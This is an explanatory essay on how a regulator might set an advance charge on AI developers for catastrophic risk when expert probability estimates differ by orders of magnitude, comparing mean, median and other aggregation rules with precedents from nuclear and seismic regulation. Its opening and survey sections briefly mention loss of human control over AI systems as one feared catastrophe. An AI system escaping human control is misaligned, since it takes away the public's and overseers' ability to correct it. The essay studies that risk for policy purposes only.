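# Which risk estimate to charge AI developers on when experts disagree by orders of magnitude

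## How a charge on catastrophic risk works, and how far the estimates spread

A charge on catastrophic AI risk is a payment that an AI developer makes in advance, in proportion to the chance that its systems cause a disaster. The disaster might be an epidemic that someone engineers with a model's help, a cyberattack that disables hospitals and power grids, or a loss of human control over the systems. A government can tax the developer, sell it a permit to train and release models, or require it to buy insurance, in which case the premium is the charge. It can also charge a fee for promising to cover losses too large for any insurer, a promise that lawyers call an indemnity.

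In all of these forms, the size of the payment depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. Published estimates run from far below 1% to more than half. Because the payment is proportional to the probability, experts who differ a thousandfold about the risk also differ a thousandfold about what a developer owes. A regulator has to turn these estimates into a single charge. She could use the average, the median or the highest, or add a margin for uncertainty. She could also decline to choose a probability and leave the price to insurers.

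### Why charge before any harm occurs

The case for charging AI developers for catastrophic risk rests on the idea of an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on other people. When a factory pollutes a river, for example, its owner keeps the profits while people downstream bear part of the cost. Early in the twentieth century, the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou argued that the state should tax such activities so that the owner bears the cost and cuts back. These are now called Pigouvian taxes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) applies the idea to AI and lists catastrophic risk among its externalities, along with higher electricity prices, lost jobs and misinformation. It also describes what American politicians have proposed so far. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax on the stock of large AI companies, and Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax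 tied to data centres' electricity use. A tax on the chance of a catastrophe would have to rely on expert opinion because, unlike stock or electricity use, that chance can't be measured directly.

Suppose a developer expects to earn $800 million from a new model, and releasing it carries a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster that falls on other people. On average the release costs those people $1 billion, which is more than the developer gains, but a developer who counts only its own money releases anyway. Suppose also that $300 million of safety work would cut the chance to 0.2%. Under a charge equal to the expected harm, a developer that releases without the safety work pays $1 billion and loses $200 million overall. If it does the safety work first, the charge falls to $200 million and it keeps a profit of $300 million after paying for the work, so it does the safety work.

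Most legal systems instead let the injured sue after the harm occurs. If the developer could pay the whole $100 billion, the prospect of a lawsuit would have the same effect as the charge, since a 1% chance of paying $100 billion also costs $1 billion on average. But if everything the developer owns is worth $20 billion, a court can take no more than that. The developer's expected bill is then $200 million without the safety work (1% of $20 billion) and $40 million with it. The work would save the developer $160 million but cost $300 million, so the developer skips it.

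The judgment-proof problem arises when a company cannot pay for the harm it causes, so the threat of later liability is too weak to make it careful. Even a company worth several hundred billion dollars on the stock market may be worth far less the day after its product causes a catastrophe. If the catastrophe were human extinction, there would be no plaintiffs and no court. Charging developers in advance avoids this problem, because they pay while they still have the money and someone is there to collect it.

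There is a further reason for charging early, and it applies even to a developer with deep pockets. The developer may think the danger small. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer who can release a model to everyone, try it out on a sample of users or withhold it, and who is more optimistic than the rest of society about harm to third parties. Without regulation, this developer releases whenever users will pay more than the harm that the developer itself expects to suffer. Other people's fears of such harm do not enter the decision. A tax on actual damage, which the developer pays after the event, does not fully correct this, because an optimist expects the tax to be small. A tax in advance, which the regulator can base on society's expectation of harm, can align the developer's incentives in the long run, though it may also push the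 developer into too much early testing. (The three economists end up preferring staged approval to either tax.)

Their model includes only one disagreement, between the developer and society, and assumes that society holds a single belief about the risk. Real regulators get advice from experts who also disagree with one another, often by more than developers and critics do.

### The formula

In its simplest form the calculation has two terms:

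charge = probability × loss

The charge is the probability of a defined catastrophe in a defined period, multiplied by the money value that the regulator places on that catastrophe. A 0.1% chance of a $100 billion loss gives a charge of $100 million, and a 1% chance of the same loss gives $1 billion. An insurer's premium would be higher, because it would also cover running costs and the capital that the insurer must hold in reserve.

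The probability and the loss must describe the same event, over the same period, for the same payer, so survey estimates can't be used directly. A developer who pays once a year owes for the risk that it alone creates in that year, while a typical survey question covers all developers together over the rest of the century. Converting a survey estimate into a yearly figure for one developer takes further assumptions, which greatly affect the result. The loss is also disputed, especially when the catastrophe is extinction, but the widest published disagreement is about the probability.

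### What the experts have published

The best-known structured attempt to estimate these risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and reported on in 2023. Its 169 participants were 89 experts on particular dangers, such as AI or nuclear war, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. They worked in teams over several stages, wrote out their reasons, tried to persuade each other and revised their figures. After months of argument, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

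The gap between estimates is wider when researchers choose participants for their views. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a group of worried participants put it at 25%, a 250-fold difference.

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has polled a broader group of researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 edition, which surveyed 2,778 researchers. The median answer among those asked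 this question, who were only part of the sample, was 5%. The peer-reviewed version, by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

The next edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026 with answers from December 2024. The median answer had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

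The mean is well above the median because probabilities cannot be lower than zero. If the median is 10%, an answer of 0% is ten points below it, while an answer of 90% is eighty points above. A minority of high answers therefore raises the mean by more than low answers can reduce it. Every survey in this field that reports both figures shows the same pattern.

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for that edition, and about one in ten researchers replied. Its staff think the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. Others suspect that the survey leans towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to an earlier round after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's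 *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that the questions' framing promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Both results can be right, because a person may put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and still worry more, day to day, about fake videos.

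The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the panel's ninth wave of questions, which went out between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. They gave separate forecasts under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median expert put it at 1%, 5% and 10% for the same dates.

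Estimates from people who work on AI safety are higher still. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers warn that the group skews towards people who had already decided the danger was serious enough to devote their careers to it.

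Individual experts have also given estimates to journalists or posted them online. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that things go very badly at 25%, without giving a date or saying what counts as very badly. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on keeping Anthropic's systems in line with human values, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts extinction at about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. In an interview quoted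 in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI research, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it."

### Why the figures do not line up

It is tempting to put all these numbers in one column and average them. The column would mix several different quantities.

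The estimates concern different events. The XPT figures of 0.38% and 3% are for extinction. AI Impacts and the summit organisers also counted a permanent loss of human control, which people could survive, and LEAP's figure is for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The definition affects the estimate even when the forecasters, the timing and the end date are the same. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave 0.38% for extinction by AI by 2100 but 2.13%, more than five times as much, for an AI catastrophe on roughly LEAP's scale.

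Estimates are higher when catastrophe is defined more loosely. LEAP's organisers also asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) falls in between. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI that acquires dangerous capabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*.

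Together, these last two studies show how little a change of definition explains on its own. LEAP's median expert also said that, if the 50-death or $100 billion event happens at all, there is a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. A quarter of 62% is about 15%, though multiplying medians gives only a rough sense of scale. LEAP's experts therefore put a looser event, with a slightly later deadline, at about 15%, while the Delphi experts put just one part of a much stricter event at 21.5%. Definitions can't account for that ordering, because the looser event with the later deadline should be more likely. The two groups were made up of different people, who answered different questions.

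The estimates also differ in their dates and conditions. AI Impacts' main question has no deadline, Hubinger and Hinton speak of a decade, and the LEAP and XPT figures run to 2100. Some estimates assume conditions that may not hold. Williams's 70% assumes that nobody regulates or slows down, which a charge is supposed to change. LEAP gives separate figures for slow and rapid progress, so a regulator who wants one number has to decide how likely rapid progress is. If she thought the two scenarios were equally likely and the only possibilities, the LEAP figure for 2100 would be 6%, the average of 2% and 10%.

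The way a question is asked can greatly change the answer. In a side survey of the general public, the XPT's organisers got a median extinction risk of 5% with one format and 1 in 15 million with another, which used different example probabilities and asked for odds instead of percentages. Experts may be less sensitive to the format. The value of the extreme estimates depends heavily on how far experts' differences reflect knowledge, rather than temperament or the selection of respondents.

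Some estimates are not separate evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 chatbots and similar models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. It cautions that the answers are not independent judgments and probably echo the training data, which includes the published polls of experts, so adding them to the other estimates would count the same opinions twice.

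Estimates also differ in what people mean by a probability, and this difference is the hardest to see. Lohn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, explains it with a die. Suppose you have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the rest. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because one side certainly has a star, and could be as high as 4/6, because all three unseen sides might have one too. Someone who must name one number might say 1/3, based on the sides they have seen. That figure combines chance, which is how the die will fall, with ignorance about what is on its sides. Economists call uncertainty about the probability itself "ambiguity", as distinct from chance with known odds.

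Lohn argues that AI risk consists mostly of ignorance. Two experts may both put the chance of catastrophe at 25%. One may have weighed strong evidence on both sides and feel sure that the chance is one in four. The other may have almost no evidence, with three times as much against catastrophe as for it. In Lohn's notation, the first expert is 25% certain of catastrophe, 75% certain of no catastrophe and not at all ignorant, while the second is 0.1% certain, 0.3% certain and 99.6% ignorant. A survey that collects one number per person records the same answer for both. He suggests also asking experts how certain they are that the catastrophe will happen and how certain they are that it will not. None of the headline figures above includes those answers.

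### Seven experts and the rules for combining them

A hypothetical example illustrates what a regulator can do with such a list. She asks seven experts for the probability that one particular developer's systems will cause a $100 billion loss in the coming year, and they answer 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. None of the surveys above asked that question, though LEAP and the Delphi study both use $100 billion as a threshold. The developer would owe $100,000 if the regulator believed only the most sceptical expert and $20 billion if she believed only the most worried.

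Real forecasts can spread this widely. Among the XPT's participants, excluding seven who answered exactly zero, estimates of the probability of extinction by AI by 2100 ranged from about 0.0001% at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. The question was different, but the spread was, if anything, slightly wider.

A charging rule is a procedure that turns many estimates into the single probability used in the formula. The most familiar is the mean. The regulator adds up the seven estimates to get 26.11%, then divides by seven to get 3.73%. She can also weight the mean, for instance by counting an expert with a good forecasting record twice. The 20% estimate makes up about three quarters of the unweighted total, and the four lowest estimates together make up less than half a percent of it.

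The median is the middle estimate, with half of the others above it and half below. On this panel it is 0.1%. It would stay the same if the most worried expert raised her answer from 20% to 90%, or if the most sceptical one lowered his to zero.

To take the geometric mean of odds, the regulator first converts every estimate to odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The regulator then averages the base-ten logarithms of the odds, so that each factor of ten counts as one equal step. The seven logarithms are about −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1.3 and −0.6, and their average is about −3.13. Converting back gives odds of roughly 0.00075, or a probability of 0.075%. When estimates span several orders of magnitude, this average tends to fall near the median. It can't be calculated if anyone answers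 exactly zero, as seven people in the XPT did, because zero has no logarithm.

An upper bound is either a high percentile of the estimates, such as the 95th, or the highest estimate. With seven people, the 95th percentile is either the highest estimate or a value between the two highest, depending on the convention, so the highest estimate, 20%, serves as the upper bound for this panel.

An ambiguity-averse figure is the mean estimate plus an amount that grows with the spread of the estimates. If all seven experts had said 3.73%, the added amount would be zero. Because their estimates range from one in a million to one in five, a regulator who dislikes ambiguity charges on a figure higher than 3.73%. How much higher depends on how strongly she dislikes ambiguity, which the estimates don't determine.

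Finally, a regulator can charge developers without choosing a probability herself. She might require them to carry insurance and let the insurers, who stand to lose their own money, set the premium. Or she might sell a limited number of permits and let the bidding set the price. The panel gives no figure for either arrangement, because the price depends on what insurers or bidders believe.

| Charging rule | Probability | Charge on a $100 billion loss |
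|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | about 0.075% | $75 million |
| Median | 0.1% | $100 million |
| Mean | 3.73% | $3.73 billion |
| Ambiguity-averse figure | above 3.73%, depending on the degree of aversion | more than $3.73 billion |
| Upper bound (highest estimate) | 20% | $20 billion |
| No probability chosen by the regulator | none | whatever insurers or bidders set |

The mean of the seven answers gives a bill about 37 times as large as the median does. Real surveys often show a much smaller gap. The mean was less than twice the median in AI Impacts' latest edition, and about 1.4 times the median among the summit's attendees. The typical answer in both groups was 10% or more, which limits how many times larger the mean can be. The choice of rule matters most when many respondents put the risk very low and a few put it very high. The XPT roughly fits that pattern, and a regulator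 asking about one developer in one year would probably see something closer to it, because most people's answers would have to be small.

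## The case for charging on the mean

The charge is meant to make a developer bear the harm that other people can expect from its decisions. To estimate that harm when experts disagree about its probability, the regulator has to allow for not knowing which of them is right, and this leads her to the mean.

### From expected harm to the mean

Suppose she treats the seven answers as competing estimates for the same developer, each with a one-in-seven chance of being right. The expected loss in the coming year ranges from $100,000 to $20 billion, depending on which answer is right. The average of the seven figures is $3.73 billion, which is the charge on the mean.

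In general:

expected harm = (w₁ × p₁ × L) + (w₂ × p₂ × L) + … = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …) × L

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the estimates, and L is the loss. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the probabilities the regulator assigns to each estimate being right, and they add up to one. Every term contains L, so she can factor it out, which leaves L times the weighted mean of the estimates, written E[p]. A developer that pays E[p] × L therefore pays the expected harm.

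The spread of the estimates doesn't affect a charge based on the mean, because expected harm is linear in the probability. When the potential harm is $100 billion, an extra percentage point adds $1 billion whether it raises an estimate from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 51%. Seven experts who all say 3.73% therefore imply the same expected harm as seven whose answers average 3.73% but run from one in a million to one in five. A risk-neutral regulator, who regards a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $1 billion, charges $3.73 billion in both cases. A charge based on the median would be $3.73 billion for the unanimous panel and $100 million for the divided one.

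### Why aversion to large losses belongs in the loss

Few people are risk-neutral about catastrophes. Many would rather have a hundred separate accidents that cost $1 billion each than one that costs $100 billion, and a regulator may want the charge to reflect that. Defenders of the mean say the regulator should do this by giving large losses more weight and leaving the probability unchanged.

In an early example from nuclear safety, the committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on reactors wanted in 1980 to give extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people at once. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the committee applied that weight to the deaths, using a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2. The coefficient makes sense only as an exponent, because multiplying every death by 1.2 would give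 large accidents no extra weight relative to small ones. On that reading, a single accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 4,000 deaths, compared with 1,000 for a thousand accidents that kill one person each.

A regulator who thinks a single $100 billion loss is 1.5 times as bad as its dollar value implies can likewise enter $150 billion in the formula, which raises the charge on the mean to $5.6 billion. Raising the probability to 5.6% instead would produce the same bill, but it would overcharge for small losses. If the seven experts gave the same answers about a $1 million loss, the same adjustment would raise that charge by half too, although nobody needs extra protection against a loss that small.

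A person can dislike unknown odds without disliking large losses, and vice versa. The derivation above excludes any dislike of unknown odds, so a regulator who charges on the mean treats a 3.73% estimate that comes from disagreement exactly like one that comes from a well-tested statistical record.

### The dispute among earthquake engineers

Engineers who design nuclear plants to withstand earthquakes have argued over the same choice. They use probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) to estimate how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a given amount. Records are far too short to measure the frequency of shaking that comes once in 100,000 years, so experts build rival models from different assumptions about faults, the largest possible earthquake and how shaking fades with distance. They arrange the models in a logic tree, where each branch is one combination of assumptions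 and has a weight. *Valorization of probabilistic seismic hazard results in Finland* (Mäntyniemi, Malm and colleagues, 2023) describes trees with 2,295 to 6,885 branches for three Finnish sites. Each branch gives a hazard curve, which shows the yearly frequency of shaking above each level.

The designers then need one curve from the bundle. They can take the mean, the median or another percentile, which engineers call a fractile. The choice hardly matters for ordinary houses, but it matters more for the rare, violent shaking that nuclear plants must survive. At one Finnish site, the mean curve is closer to the median than to the 84th percentile for shaking expected once in 100,000 years, about halfway between them for once in a million years, and closer to the 84th percentile for once in ten million years. A few branches with high hazard estimates contribute more of the mean as the event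 becomes rarer.

In 2005 two specialists, Abrahamson and Bommer, argued for using percentiles at these low frequencies, prompted by projects at Swiss nuclear plants and at Yucca Mountain, a proposed waste repository in Nevada. According to a summary by Mäntyniemi and colleagues, they observed that the mean can rise above high percentiles and force engineers to design for extreme shaking, but conceded that this alone was no reason to reject it. Their case rested on two other objections: the mean is unstable, and the weights on the branches express confidence in a model and are not probabilities. An expert who gives a branch a weight of 0.2 may find it moderately credible without believing that it has a one-in-five chance of being right. If so, the weighted average is not an expected value, and the derivation above does not apply to it.

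McGuire, Cornell and Toro replied the same year in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (2005). They argued that the mean is always preferable to a fractile when a decision-maker needs a single figure, and that cost-benefit analysis and existing safety goals already rely on the mean. Mäntyniemi and colleagues set out their supporting arguments, which apply to AI almost unchanged.

The first argument is that the mean doesn't depend on whether analysts treat an uncertainty as chance or as ignorance, while the median can. Analysts often disagree about which it is. Suppose an AI model has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw, and a flawed model has a 60% chance of causing the $100 billion loss while a sound one has none. One analyst treats the flaw as a matter of chance and reports a single probability of 3%. Another treats it as an unsettled fact and reports two possibilities, 60% with a weight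 of 0.05 and zero with a weight of 0.95. The mean is 3% in both reports, but the median is 3% in the first and zero in the second. Charging on the median would therefore bill the developer $3 billion under the first report and nothing under the second, although the analysts agree on the underlying risk. A panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found a similar pattern in earthquake models of the eastern United States. Analysts there can model earthquakes as arising at random across a region or as coming from faults whose number and position nobody knows. The second approach gives far more uncertainty about the hazard but about the same mean.

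Another argument is that means are easy to combine. Plant owners need to add the risk from strong winds to the risk from earthquakes, and a regulator who charges for engineered epidemics, cyberattacks and loss of control needs to add those risks too. Suppose three experts each put 3% on a different one of these dangers and zero on the other two. All three put the total risk at 3%. The mean for each danger is 1%, and the three means add up to 3%. The median for each danger is zero, so a regulator who charged separately on the medians would collect nothing for a risk that every expert puts at 3%.

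McGuire, Cornell and Toro also argued that analysts who consider a branch implausible should remove it or give it a low weight and explain why, rather than leave it in the tree and then pick a fractile that ignores it. Musson, a British seismologist, attacked fractiles more directly in *Against Fractiles* (2005). He argued that a percentile curve represents a single state of opinion, and that the assumptions behind it are very unlikely to all be correct. He thought that designing for that curve discards the probabilistic reasoning the analysis was meant to supply.

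The dispute depends on what the weights mean, which Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva illustrate with coins in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*. Tim has two coins that land heads 40% and 30% of the time, and Tom has three that land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If chance picks a boy and then one of his coins before every throw, the long-run frequency of heads is the mean, 54%. If the same boy throws the same coin every time, and you don't know which coin it is, the long-run frequency will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, but never 54%. Marzocchi and colleagues argue that a logic tree resembles the second case because the same model is right every year, so the mean is not the true hazard and describes the range of opinion no better than the median does.

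They are probably right about that, but the regulator is pricing the next year. Someone who must bet on the next throw of the unknown coin should still pay 54 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar on heads. Likewise, the regulator can charge on the mean without claiming that it is the true frequency. As the coin example shows, though, she must revise her weights as evidence comes in. Suppose she starts with seven equally weighted estimates, the estimates stay fixed, and the developer goes ten years without a catastrophe. By the rules of probability, the weight on the 20% estimate falls from 14% to about 2%, and the mean falls from 3.73% to 1.1%. But developers replace their models every few months, so ten years without a catastrophe from old models is weaker evidence about new ones.

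### What nuclear regulators use

American nuclear regulation uses the mean. The 1980 committee proposed limits on expected values, which the NRC history describes as weighted averages of the probabilities. A year later the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, proposed that a plant should add less than one in 100,000 a year to anyone's risk of death, and specified that the limit applied to the mean value. The NRC's final policy statement of 1986 adopted mean estimates for judging whether plants meet its goals. The best known goal is that a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.

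The committee did not rely on the mean alone. It expected independent estimates of the same risk to differ considerably, and it doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that severe fuel melting was much rarer than once in 10,000 reactor-years. It therefore set separate limits on fuel melting and on the release of radioactive material after a melt, so that one wrong probability could not remove all the protection.

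Practice in other countries is mixed. Between 2015 and 2018, Finnish researchers asked nuclear authorities and experts in several countries which curve they used for the earthquake a plant must survive. Mäntyniemi and colleagues reproduce the answers for nine countries. Belgium, Switzerland and the United Kingdom use the mean, and Finland uses the median. Germany uses the 84th percentile in the north and the median in the south. The entries for France, Spain, the Netherlands and Sweden give no statistic.

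These exceptions are weaker precedents for a charge on the median than they look. Finland applies its median to shaking expected once in 100,000 years, while Belgium and Switzerland apply the mean to shaking expected once in 10,000 years. A regulator who uses a lower estimate can compensate by requiring protection against a rarer event. The Atomic Industrial Forum likewise advised looser limits where analysts used more conservative estimates of risk. A charge has no such limit to adjust. The regulator multiplies the chosen probability by the loss, so if she moves from the mean to the median, the charge falls in the same proportion.

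### How quickly the mean pulls away from the median

There is a formula for the size of that difference when the estimates follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. Let the bell curve have its centre at μ and a standard deviation of σ, both in natural logarithms. Half the estimates lie below the centre, so the median is e^μ. The mean counts each estimate in proportion to its size, which favours the upper half of the curve, and works out at e^(μ + σ²/2). Dividing one by the other gives

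mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2)

On the logarithmic scale, the mean lies σ²/2 above the centre, or σ/2 standard deviations. It therefore falls at percentile Φ(σ/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations above its centre.

| One standard deviation multiplies an estimate by | σ | Mean ÷ median | Percentile of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 3 (half an order of magnitude) | 1.15 | 1.9 | 72nd |
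| 10 (one order) | 2.30 | 14 | 87th to 88th |
| about 32 (one and a half orders) | 3.45 | 390 | 96th |
| 100 (two orders) | 4.61 | 40,000 | 99th |

Because σ is squared in the formula, doubling the spread far more than doubles the gap between the mean and the median. The formula also accounts for the Finnish curves. When σ is 2, the mean is at the 84th percentile and is about seven times the median.

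The lognormal shape fits earthquake estimates fairly well, though not exactly. *Uses of epistemic uncertainties in the USGS National Seismic Hazard Models* (Kwong and Jaiswal, 2023) found it a reasonable approximation for most of the cases it examined in California and Hawaii. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama Bustos and Douglas, 2026) compared thirty studies of individual sites and found that the ratio of mean to median tracked the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles only moderately well. Aldama Bustos and Douglas suspect that lopsided distributions are responsible.

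The formula has a more serious defect for AI estimates, because a lognormal distribution has no upper limit and a probability cannot exceed 100%. With a median of 0.1% and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the formula gives a mean of 1.4%, but about a quarter of that comes from impossible estimates above 100%. For the seven-expert panel, with a spread of nearly two orders, the formula would put the mean at thousands of times the median, well over 100%. The panel's actual mean is 37 times the median and lies above five of the seven estimates. The table is a fair guide to how fast the two rules diverge, but a regulator should compute the mean from the estimates themselves.

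### When one expert supplies most of the charge

One expert's estimate of 20% accounts for 77% of the panel's mean. If the regulator removes that expert, the mean drops from 3.73% to 1.02% and the charge from $3.73 billion to $1.02 billion. If she removes the most sceptical expert instead, the mean rises only to 4.35%. Each percentage-point change in the 20% estimate moves the charge by $143 million.

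Earthquake models have the same weakness. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, which covers the 2023 American hazard model, warns that outlier branches can dominate the average and shows where this is likely. McGuire, who had defended the mean in 2005, later estimated how far it might move if a study were repeated with different experts. In *Precision of Seismic Hazard Evaluations in Central and Eastern North America* (McGuire, 2012), he divided the standard deviation between expert teams by the square root of the number of teams and expressed the result as a share of the mean. After adding other sources of disagreement, he concluded that the mean is uncertain by at least 25% for shaking expected once in 10,000 years and by at least 35% for shaking expected once in a million years. The first step of his method, applied to the seven-expert panel, gives about 75%. A second panel of seven from the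 same pool could easily produce a charge near $1 billion or above $6 billion.

Abrahamson and Bommer's complaint about instability is therefore stronger for AI than it was for earthquakes. A defender of the mean can answer that the charge should be sensitive to the 20% estimate because that estimate accounts for most of the expected harm. If that expert has a one-in-seven chance of being right, her estimate adds $2.86 billion to the expected loss, and a rule that ignores it charges the developer nothing for that risk. Passengers would similarly refuse to board an aircraft that one of seven mechanics gave a 20% chance of crashing, even if the median mechanic was not worried.

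They would, however, want to know what the seventh mechanic had seen. High stakes alone don't justify using the mean, since the loss multiplies the median in the same way. The reply works only if the worried expert's estimate deserves its one-seventh weight, which comes from weighting all seven panel members equally. If the regulator gave that estimate one chance in a hundred and divided the rest equally among the other six, the mean would be 1.21% and the charge $1.21 billion. McGuire, Cornell and Toro advise examining an extreme estimate, then openly keeping it, dropping it or reducing its weight before taking the average. The derivation assumes that the most worried forecasters deserve their weight, but that has to be judged on the evidence.

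The derivation also assumes that the estimates are mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2008), doubt that earthquake models ever meet those conditions, and Mäntyniemi and colleagues point to rival models built on the same recordings. AI experts likewise read the same papers and argue with the same colleagues, so three who say 5% may all be relying on the same reasoning. Someone who sees the estimates as noisy measurements of a single quantity, rather than rival accounts of it, may prefer a different average, such as the geometric mean of odds.

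Equal weights also give whoever chooses the panel power over the charge. An eighth expert who said 20% would raise the mean to 5.76% and add about $2 billion to the charge. An eighth who said one in a million would lower the mean to 3.26% and save the developer about $470 million. A regulator who charges on the mean would therefore have to fix the rules for inviting and weighting experts before seeing any of their answers.

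## The case for charging on the median or another central figure

People who favour charging on the median, or another figure near the middle of the estimates, think a charge should not depend heavily on one person's answer. If the panel's most worried member raises her estimate from 20% to 90%, the mean goes up by ten percentage points and a charge based on it rises from $3.73 billion to $13.73 billion. A charge based on the median stays at $100 million.

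### Protection from one bad answer

Some extreme answers are mistakes. XPT participants later described teammates who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and one who predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. A few such answers can badly distort a mean, but the median stays within the range of the sensible answers as long as more than half of the answers are sensible.

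A lottery example also shows how one outlier can distort the mean. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay that defends the mean, imagines ten people estimating the chance that a ticket wins. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The median is one in 100 million, but the mean is about 1%, which would make almost any ticket a bargain. Another commenter uses the same numbers in a case where the median fails. Ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine work from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says one in ten. The median is useless here, and you could not tell the two cases apart from the estimates alone.

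The headline figures from the XPT, LEAP and AI Impacts are all medians. Medians suit surveys, since readers mostly want to know what a typical respondent thinks. But a regulator setting a charge wants to know how much harm to expect, and the median may be a poor guide to that.

### The median as a majority vote

The median splits the panel evenly between those who would charge more and those who would charge less. *Aggregating Forecasts*, a set of course slides, therefore treats taking the median forecast as majority rule, but cautions that the method rests on strong assumptions.

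The median wins a majority vote against every alternative if each expert wants the charge to rest on her own estimate and likes other figures less the further they lie from it on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and Duncan Black proved this result in the 1940s. If the panel votes between the median of 0.1% and the mean of 3.73%, the four experts at or below 0.1% all choose 0.1%. If it votes between 0.1% and 0.05%, the four at or above 0.1% do. Giving each expert an equal vote may also be easier to defend in public than a formula.

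In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that, with single-peaked preferences, the median rule gives nobody a reason to misreport. If the median estimate is 0.1%, an expert who believes the risk is 20% would like a higher charge, but any answer above 0.1% leaves the median where it is, and any answer below 0.1% lowers it. Likewise, a sceptic who wants a lower charge can only leave the median unchanged or raise it by misreporting. The expert with the median estimate already has the figure she wants.

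Charging on the mean gives experts a reason to misreport. If the others answer honestly, the expert who believes the risk is 5% can bring the mean to exactly 5% by answering 13.9%, and the expert who believes it is 20% can raise the mean to 15.2% by answering 100%. Sceptics can't lower the mean nearly as much, because their answers are already close to zero. If the four lowest experts all answered zero, the mean would fall by less than 0.02 percentage points. Strategic answers from a panel like this one would therefore mostly push the charge up.

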